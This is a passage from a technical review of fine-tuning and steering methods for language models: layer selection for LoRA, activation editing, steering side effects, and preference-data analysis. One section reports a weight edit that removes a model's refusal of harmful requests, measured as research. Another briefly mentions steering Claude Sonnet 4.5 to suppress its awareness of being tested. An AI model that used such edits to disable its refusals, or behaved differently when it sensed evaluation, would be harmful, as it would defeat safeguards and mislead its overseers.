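averaged over $N$ inputs. If the top token has a probability of 0.6, which falls to 0.5 without the attention block and to 0.2 without the MLP block, the layer scores 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 on that input. The method then trains LoRA adapters on the 30% of layers with the highest scores. With 30 inputs, the ranking takes about a minute or less on one GPU and needs no labels.

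Zuo and colleagues tested whether one ranking of layers works for every task. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer model, on four sets of instructions and found the seven most important layers for each. They compared these layers using Jaccard similarity, the number of layers in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The groups for Chinese instructions and for programming contained 11 different layers and shared only layers 0, 1 and 2, so their similarity was 3/11, or 27.3%. The groups for the Chinese and English versions of the same instruction set shared six of eight layers, or 75%. The average over all pairs was 39.5%.

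Zuo and colleagues conclude that the important layers depend heavily on the task. But 39.5% is about twice the value expected by chance, since two random sets of seven layers out of 24 share about two. Some of the disagreement is also noise. When they repeated the ablation ranking for this model with different samples of 30 inputs, the similarity was only 65%. So the important layers vary between tasks, but less than comparing 39.5% with perfect agreement would imply.

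On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Adaptive-LoRA chose 8 of 28 layers. At rank 16, it trained 0.85 million parameters, compared with 2.98 million for LoRA on all layers. It averaged 59.1% on eight commonsense tests and 43.3% on three mathematics tests, while all-layer LoRA averaged 56.9% and 41.1%. The advantage disappeared in larger models. Both methods scored 82.5% on Qwen3-8B, and all-layer LoRA was 0.2 points ahead on Qwen3-32B. Averaged over three seeds, however, Adaptive-LoRA was about 0.2 points ahead on both models.

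Even the gains on smaller models are hard to interpret. Zuo and colleagues used a single learning rate, and all-layer LoRA improved by 12 points between rank 4 and rank 32. This suggests that training was far from complete. If so, a better learning rate could easily add two points. On Qwen2.5-3B, the gain falls from 1.9 points to 0.3 without one test of physical common sense, on which all-layer LoRA scored 60.6% at rank 16 but 76.0% at rank 8.

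### Located layers against random ones

The comparison with other choices of layers says more about the ranking itself. Zuo and colleagues trained a 36-layer model on Chinese instructions and varied both the number of layers and the way of choosing them. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better:

| Layers trained | Random | First layers | Last layers | By ablation |
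|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.62 | 21.06 | 24.86 | 21.05 |
| 8 | 19.48 | 17.32 | 19.79 | 17.11 |
| 12 | 16.42 | 14.06 | 15.00 | 12.32 |
| 20 | 9.84 | 9.77 | 10.33 | 9.04 |
| 28 | 7.30 | 6.55 | 8.04 | 6.97 |
| 32 | 6.30 | 6.03 | 7.08 | 6.32 |
| 36 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

Choosing layers by the ablation ranking beat choosing them at random for almost every number of layers trained, by 25% with 12 layers. But training the first layers did about as well with 4 or 8 layers, and better with 28 or 32. The ranking was clearly better only between about 12 and 20 layers. Early layers also tend to score highly in the ablation test because all later layers depend on their output. Much of the ranking's benefit may therefore come from favoring early layers, which requires no analysis.

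Training all 36 layers gave the lowest perplexity, less than half that of the best choice of 12 layers. On the commonsense tests, however, training a similar share of the layers had worked better than training all of them. Perplexity depends on every token of a written answer, while scores on those tests depend only on whether the model picks the right option.

Zuo and colleagues also compared the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on English instructions using different choices of layers. It scored 75.2% with layers chosen for those instructions, 73.5% with layers chosen using programming prompts, and 70.2% with random layers. About two-thirds of the gain over random layers therefore didn't depend on choosing layers for the right task. They did not report accuracy for training the first layers, or how much accuracy varied between random choices.

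Another result suggests that the high-scoring early layers are not essential to train. Zuo and colleagues trained eight layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, chosen first from the whole network and then from its second half alone. Excluding the first half raised perplexity by 0.6% on programming and 1.8% on English instructions. It also made training about 1.3 times faster, because the error signal did not have to pass back through the early layers and the model could reuse their saved outputs. An engineer who wants faster training might well accept the higher perplexity.

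*Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) found no benefit from choosing layers by probing activations. It trained eight of the 36 layers in Qwen 2.5 3B on scheduling problems. Accuracy was 39.8% with the layers chosen by probing and 40.7% with random layers, and the spread between runs was 3.5 and 2.6 points respectively. This doesn't necessarily contradict Adaptive-LoRA, because the probing method chose the last eight layers, and in the table above the last eight also did no better than random ones.

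### Other ways to rank layers

Ablation is only one way to choose. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2024), in *A Semantic-based Layer Freezing Approach to Efficient Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, started from an idea of what each layer ought to contain. They represent the current token by a vector $r_i$ at the input and the correct next token by a vector $r_o$ at the output. In a model with $m$ layers, they assume that the ideal state after layer $k$ lies on a straight line between the two:

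$$r_k = \left(1 - \frac{k}{m}\right) r_i + \frac{k}{m}\, r_o .$$

For each training example, the method finds the layer whose actual state is closest in direction to this ideal. It freezes everything before that layer and trains the rest. The reasoning is that the model's state still points in the right direction at that layer, so only the computation from there on needs correcting.

This method had the best average accuracy on five of the six models tested. With Pythia-410M, for example, it averaged 73.5% over five text-classification datasets, compared with 72.0% for training the last half of the layers and 58.4% for training all of them. The 58.4% probably reflects a failed baseline, since training all layers scored 34.8% on a six-emotion dataset where training the last half scored 75.7%. Gu and colleagues did not compare their choice of layers with a random choice. The straight line is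 also doubtful, since multilingual models seem to detour through a shared space of concepts.

A simpler approach is to adapt only the layers that change their input most. Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, found these layers by comparing representations before and after each one, and put adapters on the top half. This performed as well as LoRA on all layers and better than simple rules for choosing layers.

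Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, used the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output at the last token of the prompt, and trained only layers with an average below 0.85. A layer that turned $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 1)$ would have a similarity of 0.71 and get an adapter, while one that produced $(1, 0.3)$ would have a similarity of 0.96 and stay frozen. The ranking took 2.8 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model. It also agreed closely with a more expensive one based on squared gradients, with rank correlations between −0.76 and −0.91. (They are negative because layers with low similarity had large gradients.)

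What set this study apart was that it also measured what the models forgot. After training on mathematics, the average scores were:

| Model and method | Mathematics | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| LoRA on all layers | 65.8% | 43.8% |
| LoRA on selected layers | 66.9% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, before training | 32.6% | 33.4% |
| LoRA on all layers | 51.8% | 25.8% |
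| LoRA on random layers | 51.4% | 27.1% |
| LoRA on selected layers | 52.2% | 31.8% |

Selecting layers barely changed the mathematics scores, but it kept nearly all of the larger model's commonsense ability. The result for random layers is harder to interpret, because guessing would score about 28% on these three commonsense tests. The small model had little commonsense ability to lose. Pang and colleagues report that selected layers also beat random ones in the other three models.

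The commonsense scores may partly measure whether a model answers in the expected format. Llama-3-8B scored 32.0% before fine-tuning and 61.7% after all-layer LoRA on programming examples, which seem unlikely to have taught it that much common sense. Even so, the choice of layers affected forgetting more than any other outcome, and most studies of layer selection don't report forgetting.

Gradients remain a strong alternative to all of these. *Aletheia* (2026) trains the half of the layers with the largest gradients on the new data, which shortened training by 15 to 28%. Gradients measure how the loss would respond to changing a layer's weights, which is closer to what an engineer wants to know than what zero-ablation measures.

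### Predicting which parts will matter after training

All the methods based on the frozen model could fail if the model can't yet do the task, because it may not contain the mechanism they are supposed to find. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Navigating by Old Maps*, published in May. They repeatedly extracted circuits from Mistral-7B during fine-tuning, treating each weight matrix of an attention head or MLP block as one component. The circuits changed even for tasks that the model had mastered before fine-tuning, and the attention components changed more than the MLP ones.

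They then trained only the components in the original circuit. On an arithmetic task, they tried nine circuit sizes, from 500 to 4,000 components. Accuracy was between 71% and 76% with the circuit's components, and between 72% and 75% with the same number of random ones. Both did better than training everything, so the benefit came from training fewer components. Accuracy improved noticeably when they used the circuit from a model that had already been fine-tuned. Choosing the right components could therefore help, but finding them this way requires fine-tuning the model first.

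*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, August 2026) tried to predict the later circuit from a much shorter run. The method fine-tunes the model for one pass through 1% of the training data, at 1% of the normal learning rate. This produces a small weight change, $\Delta\theta$, probably in the same direction as full training. The full change is then roughly $K\Delta\theta$, for some large $K$.

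Let $E(\theta)$ be a component's importance at weights $\theta$, as estimated by attribution patching, and let $S(\theta)$ be the gradient of $E$ with respect to the weights. $S$ describes how the component's importance will change as training proceeds. The method estimates the importance after training as

$$E_{\text{after}} \approx E(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right]\cdot K\Delta\theta .$$

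This is the starting importance plus the average rate of change times the distance. Because nobody knows the right $K$ in advance, the method averages the result over ten values of $K$.

A component with a single weight shows why the trial run isn't enough by itself. Suppose its importance is $E = 1 + 4\theta^2$, so $S = 8\theta$. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, the trial run moves $\theta$ to 0.01, and $K$ is 50.

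| Measured at | Importance |
|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1 |
| Model after the trial run | 1.0004 |
| Extrapolated weights | $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 4)\times 0.5 = 2$ |

A second component with a constant importance of 1.5 would rank higher in the first two cases and lower in the third. The estimate is exact here because $E$ is quadratic and training moves in a straight line, but neither is true of a real network.

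The formula also suggests a simpler method. Since $S$ is the gradient of $E$, integrating it along a straight line gives the difference in $E$ between the endpoints. One could therefore set the weights to $\theta + K\Delta\theta$ and run ordinary attribution patching there. Chen and colleagues did not include this among their baselines.

They used the predicted importance in two ways. One version trained the top 20% of individual weights and froze the rest. The other gave every weight matrix a LoRA adapter, but with a rank between 1 and 32 depending on its importance. For Mistral-7B, the accuracies were:

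| How the parameters were chosen | Boolean logic, weights | Arithmetic, weights | Boolean logic, adapters | Arithmetic, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 69.3% | 15.7% | 99.7% | 71.8% |
| At random | 88.3% | 43.8% | 99.6% | 76.4% |
| From the frozen model | 87.5% | 55.8% | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| From the trial run | 92.8% | 87.2% | 99.96% | 99.6% |
| By extrapolation | 98.5% | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |

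The trial run alone accounts for most of the improvement in arithmetic. Extrapolation became more useful as the sums got longer or needed more steps, while rankings from the frozen model and the trial run did increasingly badly. The method also remained the most accurate of those compared when tested on LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen3-30B with problems of five or six steps. The time needed to locate components rose steeply with model size, but the method was still among the fastest for localisation.

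These are large gains, but the tasks were unusual. The arithmetic questions had seven answer options, some with strings of random letters, and the model had to reply with the letter of the right option. Guessing would score 14%, so training all the weights, which scored 15.7%, achieved almost nothing. Every method used the same learning rate, which evidently didn't suit training all the weights. The model also started near 0% on Boolean logic, where always answering "True" should get about half the questions right. It must have been failing to answer in the expected format, so part of what it learned was probably just that format.

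It is also unclear how well the method predicts the final circuit. Chen and colleagues compared the method's 50 most important components with those of a fully fine-tuned model on four other tasks. The overlap was 28 to 36% for the adapter version, compared with 18 to 24% for the frozen model. The adapter version still misses about two-thirds of the components. Either the missed components are not needed for high accuracy, or the method helps for a reason other than predicting the circuit.

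It also takes more compute than a 1% trial run. Chen and colleagues found a suitable range of $K$ using a model they had already fine-tuned on the task. They later trained a small network to predict $K$ from the model's activations, but the training targets also came from a fully fine-tuned model. This may matter little in practice, because a single random $K$ from the right range gave nearly the same accuracy as the average of ten.

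### Does the novelty of the task explain the disagreement?

Zuo and colleagues use the frozen model to choose which layers to train, but Chen and colleagues argue that it can be misleading. Both could be right if the frozen model is a good guide only for familiar tasks.

Some of the evidence fits. When Chen and colleagues trained individual weights, choosing them from the frozen model instead of by extrapolation lowered the score by 43 points on arithmetic and 11 on Boolean logic, two tasks on which Mistral-7B had started near zero. It lowered the score by only 0.8 points on language understanding, which includes tasks the model could already do fairly well. (The paper reports its own method's scores for language understanding twice, ten points apart, and the 0.8-point gap comes from the only comparison that includes the frozen model.) *Navigating by Old Maps* shows a similar pattern. The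 attention part of a circuit changed by 0.9 to 1.1 units on tasks with an initial accuracy above 70%, and by 1.4 to 1.9 units on tasks below 40%.

But if novelty made the frozen model misleading, its ranking should be no better than a random choice on new tasks. In the August experiments, choosing weights by the ranking beat choosing them at random by 12 points on arithmetic, which was new to the model. On Boolean logic and language understanding, the difference was less than a point either way. In May, the ranking had given no advantage on arithmetic. Novelty can't explain why the two studies disagree, because arithmetic was new to the model in both. They used different question formats, and the May study also trained the model to preserve its answers on a second task.

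The size of the units seems to matter at least as much. With the same model and arithmetic task, relying on the frozen model lowered the score by 43 points when 80% of the weights were frozen, but by only 16.5 when every matrix kept at least a small adapter. A wrong ranking does less damage if the parts it undervalues can still learn. Adaptive-LoRA freezes most layers, but each layer it trains contains every type of matrix and thousands of neurons, so training can build what the task needs in many ways. An error in the ranking is therefore less likely to exclude something irreplaceable.

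Zuo and colleagues also didn't test their method on a task that was clearly new to the model. They compared layer rankings before and after training and found rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.89. But both rankings measure how much a layer affects the model's output, and an early layer will have a large effect before and after almost any fine-tuning. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the rankings identify the most useful layers to train.

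Another explanation, from *Navigating by Old Maps*, is that localisation works for knowledge, which sits mostly in stable MLP blocks, but not for skills, which depend on attention. In the paper's main test, unlearning applied to located components removed knowledge of biology slightly better than unlearning applied to random ones (73.6% against 71.6%), while for the skill of continuing a repeated pattern the results were almost the same (95.5% against 95.2%). A two-point difference on one task is weak support for such a general rule.

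Separating these explanations would require varying the novelty of the task while keeping everything else the same. For example, an experiment could train a single model on additions of increasing length, after first teaching it the answer format so that a low initial score means it can't add. It would then test layers chosen from the frozen model, by extrapolation, and by gradient against the first layers and several random draws, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. If novelty is the explanation, the frozen model's choice should beat random layers on short sums and lose that advantage as the sums get longer.

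## Can a model be adapted by editing its activations?

Fine-tuning only selected layers or weights still requires training. Steering edits activations without changing the weights, and an engineer can adjust its strength for each request. Prompts are just as easy to change, though, and they outperformed steering in AxBench. Steering is therefore worth using only if it can do something prompts can't, or do the work of fine-tuning with fewer resources.

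### Building a steering vector

Suppose a company wants its support assistant to give shorter answers. An engineer collects some short answers and some long ones, runs them through the model, and records the activation of each at one layer. As Fan, Cheng and colleagues explain in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), the steering vector is the average activation of the texts with the wanted behaviour minus the average of those without it, which here means

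$$v = \bar h_{\text{short}} - \bar h_{\text{long}}.$$

While the model generates an answer, each activation $h$ at that layer becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Suppose two short answers have the activations $(4, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$, and two long ones have $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$. The averages are $(3, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$, so $v = (2, 1)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an activation of $(0, 3)$ becomes $(1, 3.5)$. If the second coordinate stands for formality, the edit also makes the assistant more formal, because the short examples happened to be more formal than the long ones. Using pairs of texts that differ only in length would avoid this.

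Because the steering vector is the same for every input, adding it has the same effect as changing the constant term $b$ in a layer that computes $Wh + b$, as *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out. In this sense, steering is a tiny form of fine-tuning, except that the vector is computed from averages instead of by an optimiser.

### Learning the edit

An optimiser can learn the edit too. Representation fine-tuning, introduced in *ReFT* (2024), freezes the model and trains a small function that rewrites its activations. The main version replaces $h$ with

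$$h + R^\top (Wh + b - Rh).$$

The $r$ rows of $R$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and $Rh$ gives the coordinates of $h$ along them. The formula replaces those coordinates with $Wh + b$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

With two dimensions and $r = 1$, let $R = (1, 0)$, $W = (0, 2)$ and $b = 1$. An activation of $(3, 2)$ gets a new first coordinate of $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$ and becomes $(5, 2)$. An activation of $(3, -1)$ becomes $(-1, -1)$. The edit raised the first coordinate in one case and lowered it in the other, which adding a fixed vector could not do.

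ReFT grew out of an interpretability experiment, a refined form of activation patching. To test whether a few directions in a model's activations carry a concept, researchers replace the values along only those directions with values from a second input. ReFT uses the same formula but learns the new values instead of taking them from another input.

According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the edit needs about $2rd$ parameters at each place it is applied, while a steering vector with an adjustable strength needs $d + 1$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 4$, the edit needs about 33,000 parameters and the steering vector needs 4,097.

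On LLaMA-7B, ReFT trained parameters equal to 0.031% of the model's total, compared with 0.826% for LoRA. ReFT averaged higher than LoRA on eight commonsense tests (80.2% against 74.7%) but lower on four arithmetic tests (42.6% against 46.9%). Tuning may explain part of the commonsense gap, because the ReFT team tuned its own settings but took the LoRA scores from earlier papers. On arithmetic, the paper suggests that ReFT did worse because it edited the activations of only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and the effect may weaken as the model writes out its reasoning.

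In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) selected which attention heads to edit before learning the edits. They first scaled each head's output $z$ to $(1 + A) \odot z$, where $A$ is a vector of scaling factors for that head and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. They trained these factors on the task, with a penalty that pushed them towards zero, and selected the heads whose factors were largest after training. They then discarded the factors and trained a vector to add to each selected head's output.

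For Llama 2-7B, LoFiT trains 128 numbers for each of 96 heads, or about 12,000 parameters, while LoRA trains 4.2 million. With 500 training examples or fewer, LoFiT averaged 74.1% on tests of truthfulness and simple reasoning, and LoRA averaged 72.6%. LoRA was 1.2 points ahead on Gemma-7B, and 1.3 points ahead on commonsense and mathematics with both Llama models tested.

LoFiT's controls separate the effect of learning the vectors from the effect of choosing the heads. These are averages over three tasks for Llama 2-7B, with 32 heads edited in each case:

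| Heads | Vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by probes | Difference between averages | 45.4% |
| Chosen by probes | Learned | 72.5% |
| Chosen at random | Learned | 68.8% |
| Chosen by LoFiT | Learned | 73.7% |

On the same heads, learned vectors scored 27 points higher than computed ones. Choosing the heads well helped much less, adding at most 5 points over a random choice and about 4 on average across three models. LoFiT also needs a training run on the task to choose the heads, much like the trial runs that worked best for choosing weights.

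### What later comparisons found

Neither ReFT nor LoFiT has held its early lead. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on six tasks, using five runs per setting and tuning the learning rate each time. On average, ReFT ended 3 to 11 points behind full fine-tuning and LoFiT 2 to 9 points behind, while LoRA ranged from 2 points behind to 1 point ahead. Some of these gaps reflect runs that failed outright. LoFiT's largest gap comes mostly from a single two-choice test, on which it scored 48.7%, about what guessing would give.

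The paper's own method adds $W_2 W_1 h$ to the residual stream after every layer, where $W_1$ maps $h$ to a few dimensions and $W_2$ maps it back. It trained at most 0.04% of the parameters and averaged within 0.9 points of full fine-tuning. It beat LoRA on the two smallest models but trailed it by 1.7 points on Qwen3-4B.

Adila and colleagues credit where the edit is made. Editing only the MLP block's output misses what attention contributes and what the residual stream already carried, and in one model the MLP output was only 40 to 70% the size of the layer's full output. But ReFT also edits the residual stream, and they ran it at every layer, so location can't explain why it did so much worse. The form of the edit is a more likely explanation, since ReFT requires the rows of $R$ to be orthogonal.

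A second comparison supports this. In *PreFT*, Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions using a version of ReFT without that constraint. Depending on the rank, this version scored 46 to 53% when it edited every token, and LoRA scored 49 to 51%.

They also tested whether the effect of an edit to the prompt fades as the answer gets longer, by training models to write texts of a requested length, up to 20,000 tokens. LoRA applied only to the prompt matched the requested lengths as well as ordinary LoRA did. With ReFT applied only to the prompt, the model unexpectedly often kept writing until it hit the limit of 32,000 tokens. Neither model drifted back to its original behaviour, probably because later tokens keep attending to the edited prompt. Fading is therefore a doubtful explanation for ReFT's weak performance on arithmetic.

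### Predicting whether steering will work

Once the layer is fixed, a steering vector computed from averages has only one setting to tune, its strength, but that must be chosen carefully. Fan and colleagues steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts at many strengths, producing 1.4 million answers. A judge model counted an answer as a success if it showed the concept and still responded coherently to the prompt.

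As the steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, because weak steering left the concept out and strong steering damaged the answer. Across all strengths, 11 to 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. A tuned vector can do better, since these figures include many strengths that were bound to fail. A harder problem is that the range of strengths that worked varied between concepts and, to a lesser degree, between prompts. Formatting was the most difficult to steer. Concepts such as emojis or capital letters succeeded in 7 to 15% of cases, compared with 13 to 30% for behaviours such as asking a clarifying question.

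Trying every steering strength on every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Fan and colleagues looked for early signs of the outcome. They had the steered model generate up to six tokens, then ran the same text through the unsteered model and compared the activations at several layers. A classifier then used measures such as the angle between the shift in activations and the steering vector to predict whether steering would be too weak, successful or too strong.

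For vectors built from averages, the classifier reached a macro-F1 score of about 0.72 on concepts absent from its training data. This score weights the three outcomes equally, and 1 is perfect. The first two tokens supplied over 75% of the useful signal, and the direction of the shift was more informative than its size. The classifier detected about nine in ten cases of excessive strength, but it misclassified 20 to 37% of successes as steering that was too weak.

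The classifier is accurate enough to speed up tuning. When Fan and colleagues tried strengths in the order it recommended, up to 20 per prompt, they found a working one about 98% as often as an exhaustive search, while generating only 11% as much text. They still needed the judge to confirm each success, so a live assistant would need an extra model call to adjust itself to each question this way.

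### Forecasting side effects

Steering a model toward shorter answers might also make them less careful or less friendly. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects for 67 behaviours in three open models. They steered one behaviour at a time, at five strengths that kept the text coherent, and had a judge model score all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4.

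Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. A single pattern accounted for roughly 64% of the variation. In this pattern, behaviours such as taking initiative and explaining in depth became more common as concise answers became rarer, and vice versa. The company can therefore expect shorter answers to contain fewer explanations and suggestions.

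Engineers often check for side effects by measuring the angle between two steering vectors. This check can't work in general because the angle is the same whichever vector is applied, but the side effects can differ. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Vectors that overlapped only slightly with the refusal direction could still affect refusal.

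Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. They represent the steered behaviour $i$ by its vector $v_i$ and the affected behaviour $j$ by a probe $r_j$, which reads the activations four or five layers later. A matrix $P$, fitted to ordinary unsteered text, predicts what becomes of a shift on its way between the two layers. The forecast is

$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j \cdot (P v_i).$$

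In the simplest case, $P$ changes nothing. If the vectors are $v_A = (1, 0)$ and $v_B = (0, 1)$ and the probes are $r_A = (1, -0.5)$ and $r_B = (0.5, 1)$, then steering A raises B by 0.5, and steering B lowers A by 0.5. The two vectors are at right angles, so someone who checked only the angle between them would expect no side effects.

Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. These figures exclude the 21 to 30 behaviours in each model that the probes could not recognise reliably. The forecast was less good at predicting the size of effects, because some behaviours are more sensitive than others to any steering. The forecast needs only 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers, while the full measurement needs about 128,000 steered ones. An engineer could use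 it to decide which behaviours to test before release, but not to replace the tests.

How later layers respond to an edit also matters when choosing a feature to steer. Anthropic gives an example with two features that both respond to the word "green" and look alike in the usual descriptions. When asked for the colour of grass, the model answers "Green". Suppressing one feature changes this answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect. The second feature connects mainly to later features for the colour codes that web pages use. When the model is asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changes its answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

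Anthropic researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the effective feature from groups of three to five similar ones. A score of 0 means always ranking the right feature first, and random guessing gives 0.5. The model's score improved from 0.446 to 0.355 when it also saw each feature's later connections. This result is preliminary because the test used only ten groups, and the model still often ranked the wrong feature first.

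### Steering built into the weights

A company that publishes its model's weights can't make users apply a steering vector, so it may prefer to store the edit in the weights. Let $d$ be a vector of length 1 for some behaviour, and $W$ a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream. Replacing $W$ with

$$W - a\,d d^\top W$$

removes a share $a$ of everything that $W$ adds along $d$. If $W$ would have added $(3, 2)$ and $d = (1, 0)$, it now adds $(0, 2)$ with $a = 1$, or $(1.5, 2)$ with $a = 0.5$. A plus sign in place of the minus sign amplifies the behaviour. The edited model takes no extra computation to run.

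In August, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether such edits last. They built two of them into each of five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One suppressed the refusal of harmful requests, and the other shortened answers. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each edited model on general data, either by SFT or by reinforcement learning with a reward model. The averages were:

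| | Original | Edited | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of a brief answer, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

Only about 0.1% of the SFT data were refusals, yet SFT restored most of the lost behaviour. Almost nothing in that data rewarded longer answers, and the three Llama models stayed brief. The other two models' answers grew longer again, and SOLAR-10.7B's returned to their original length. SFT and reinforcement learning used different data, so the table doesn't show that reinforcement learning undoes less of the edit.

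Glass and colleagues also measured how much of the edit the training had undone. The length of $d^\top W$ shows how strongly a matrix writes along $d$, so they computed

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{tuned}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{original}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}.$$

A value of 0 means that the edit is intact, and 1 means that the matrix writes along $d$ as strongly as it did before the edit. The average was 0.004, and no run reached 0.02, even when refusal had returned completely. Training changed the weights along $d$ more than along random directions, but what it added was nearly orthogonal to what the edit had removed, with a cosine of 0.07.

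Glass and colleagues conclude that the models worked around the edit. If so, refusal can be blocked at the refusal direction even though it isn't located there. This would fit the findings that backup heads take over when researchers remove a component, and that an edit can change a fact at layers where tracing did not find it. Removing a direction shows that the current model depends on it, but not that the model has no other way to produce the behaviour, or that it won't learn one with a little training.

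However, the weights alone don't prove that refusal no longer depends on $d$. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, but a small change that responds to the right inputs might be enough to send a refusal signal along $d$ again. Removing $d$ a second time from the fine-tuned models would help settle the question, but Glass and colleagues did not try it. If the models still refused, refusal would have to depend on something other than $d$.

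In either case, the behaviour may have changed even if the edit is intact, so an engineer has to test the behaviour again after any further training. Someone who steers the model while it runs can fix this more easily, by computing a new vector from the fine-tuned model.

### Steering, prompting or fine-tuning

Prompting is the natural first attempt when the desired behavior can be described in words. A steering vector allows finer adjustment because its strength can take any value, but the usable range may be narrow and may vary from question to question. If neither method gives reliable control and a few hundred examples are available, training works better. Training can learn an edit to either activations or weights, and recent comparisons give no strong reason to expect better answers from one than from the other.

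Editing activations can make an adapted model faster to run, though the number of trained parameters is a poor guide to speed. A company that runs one adapted model can merge a LoRA adapter into the weights, so the adapter doesn't slow the model down. A service with a separate adapter for every customer can't do this. It processes the tokens of a prompt together but writes an answer one token at a time, and has to load many adapters from memory at every step. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues avoid this repeated loading by applying the adapter only to the prompt. With 512 adapters on Llama-3.1-70B, this nearly doubled the number of tokens generated per second, but there was a small loss of quality. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapting every token gave better results in seven of eight comparisons after SFT, by up to 3.4 points. LoRA gained almost as much speed as ReFT, which edits activations, so the speedup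 comes from not adapting the answer's tokens rather than from editing activations.

Ostermann and colleagues rate steering as more specific than prompting or LoRA, meaning that it affects unrelated behaviour less. The 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour make this hard to accept without a direct test. Ong and colleagues did not measure the side effects of prompting or training for the same changes, and a prompt that asks for short answers presumably also reduces how much the model explains. The evidence on durability has a similar gap, because Glass and colleagues did not compare their edited models with models trained to behave the same way.

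Steering is most clearly better than prompting when a prompt would defeat its own purpose. For example, researchers used steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. A prompt would probably not have worked, since telling the model that it wasn't being tested might well have made it more likely to suspect a test.

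## Can a model's representations predict what a dataset will teach it?

Engineers usually look for the side effects of fine-tuning by testing the finished model, so they find only the ones they thought to test for. Suppose a company trains its support assistant with direct preference optimization (DPO), and the preferred answers in its data happen to contain more links than the rejected ones. The assistant may learn to add links, including invented ones. Someone who noticed this pattern beforehand could fix the data before training.

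Before training on a preference dataset, researchers can run it through the model and see which internal concepts separate preferred answers from rejected ones. This could help them predict how training will change the model, trace the change to particular examples, or prevent it by removing those examples. These are separate problems, because a prediction can be right even if no small set of examples is responsible, and removing the worst examples may leave many others that have the same effect.

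### Sorting 260,000 pairs by concept

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, using Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 built for its Olmo 3 models. The researchers work at Goodfire, which sells the method as part of its Silico platform.

Bhalla and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's companion SFT data and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the resulting model. The SAE's roughly 65,000 features were often too narrow to represent a whole behaviour, so the researchers grouped features that tend to be active in the same texts into 814 clusters.

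Next, they ran both answers of every pair through the model. For each feature $g$, they recorded the share of tokens on which it was active in the preferred answer, $c_g$, and in the rejected one, $r_g$. A pair's score for a cluster $R$ is

$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{g \in R}\left(\mathbf{1}[c_g > 0.01] - \mathbf{1}[r_g > 0.01]\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a cluster has four features that respond to refusals. If two of them pass the threshold in the rejected answer and none do in the preferred one, the pair scores −0.5. A feature that passes in both answers cancels out.

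An average over the whole dataset would hide differences between requests, since refusing is right for some and wrong for others. Bhalla and colleagues therefore sorted the pairs into 512 groups by what the answers were about, using the sum $c_g + r_g$, which is the same whichever answer was preferred. Using the difference would have built the preference they wanted to test into the groups.

For every group and cluster, they then subtracted the average score outside the group from the average inside it. If the refusal cluster averages −0.3 among violent stories and −0.05 elsewhere, the difference is −0.25, and the data probably teach the model to refuse such stories less. The subtraction also removes effects found throughout the dataset, such as preferred answers being longer. By default, the tool shows only differences that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

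A second version of the method selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly express some concept, then tests whether the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs differ in an unusual way. This suits rare problems, because a group of prompts often makes up only about 0.1% of the data.

### Predicted and measured changes

Bhalla and colleagues checked the forecasts by training the model on Dolci with DPO. They had it answer Dolci prompts before and after training, and measured how much each cluster's activity changed. The first version's forecasts explained 90% of the variation in the measured changes ($R^2 = 0.9$), and the prompt-based version's forecasts explained 58%.

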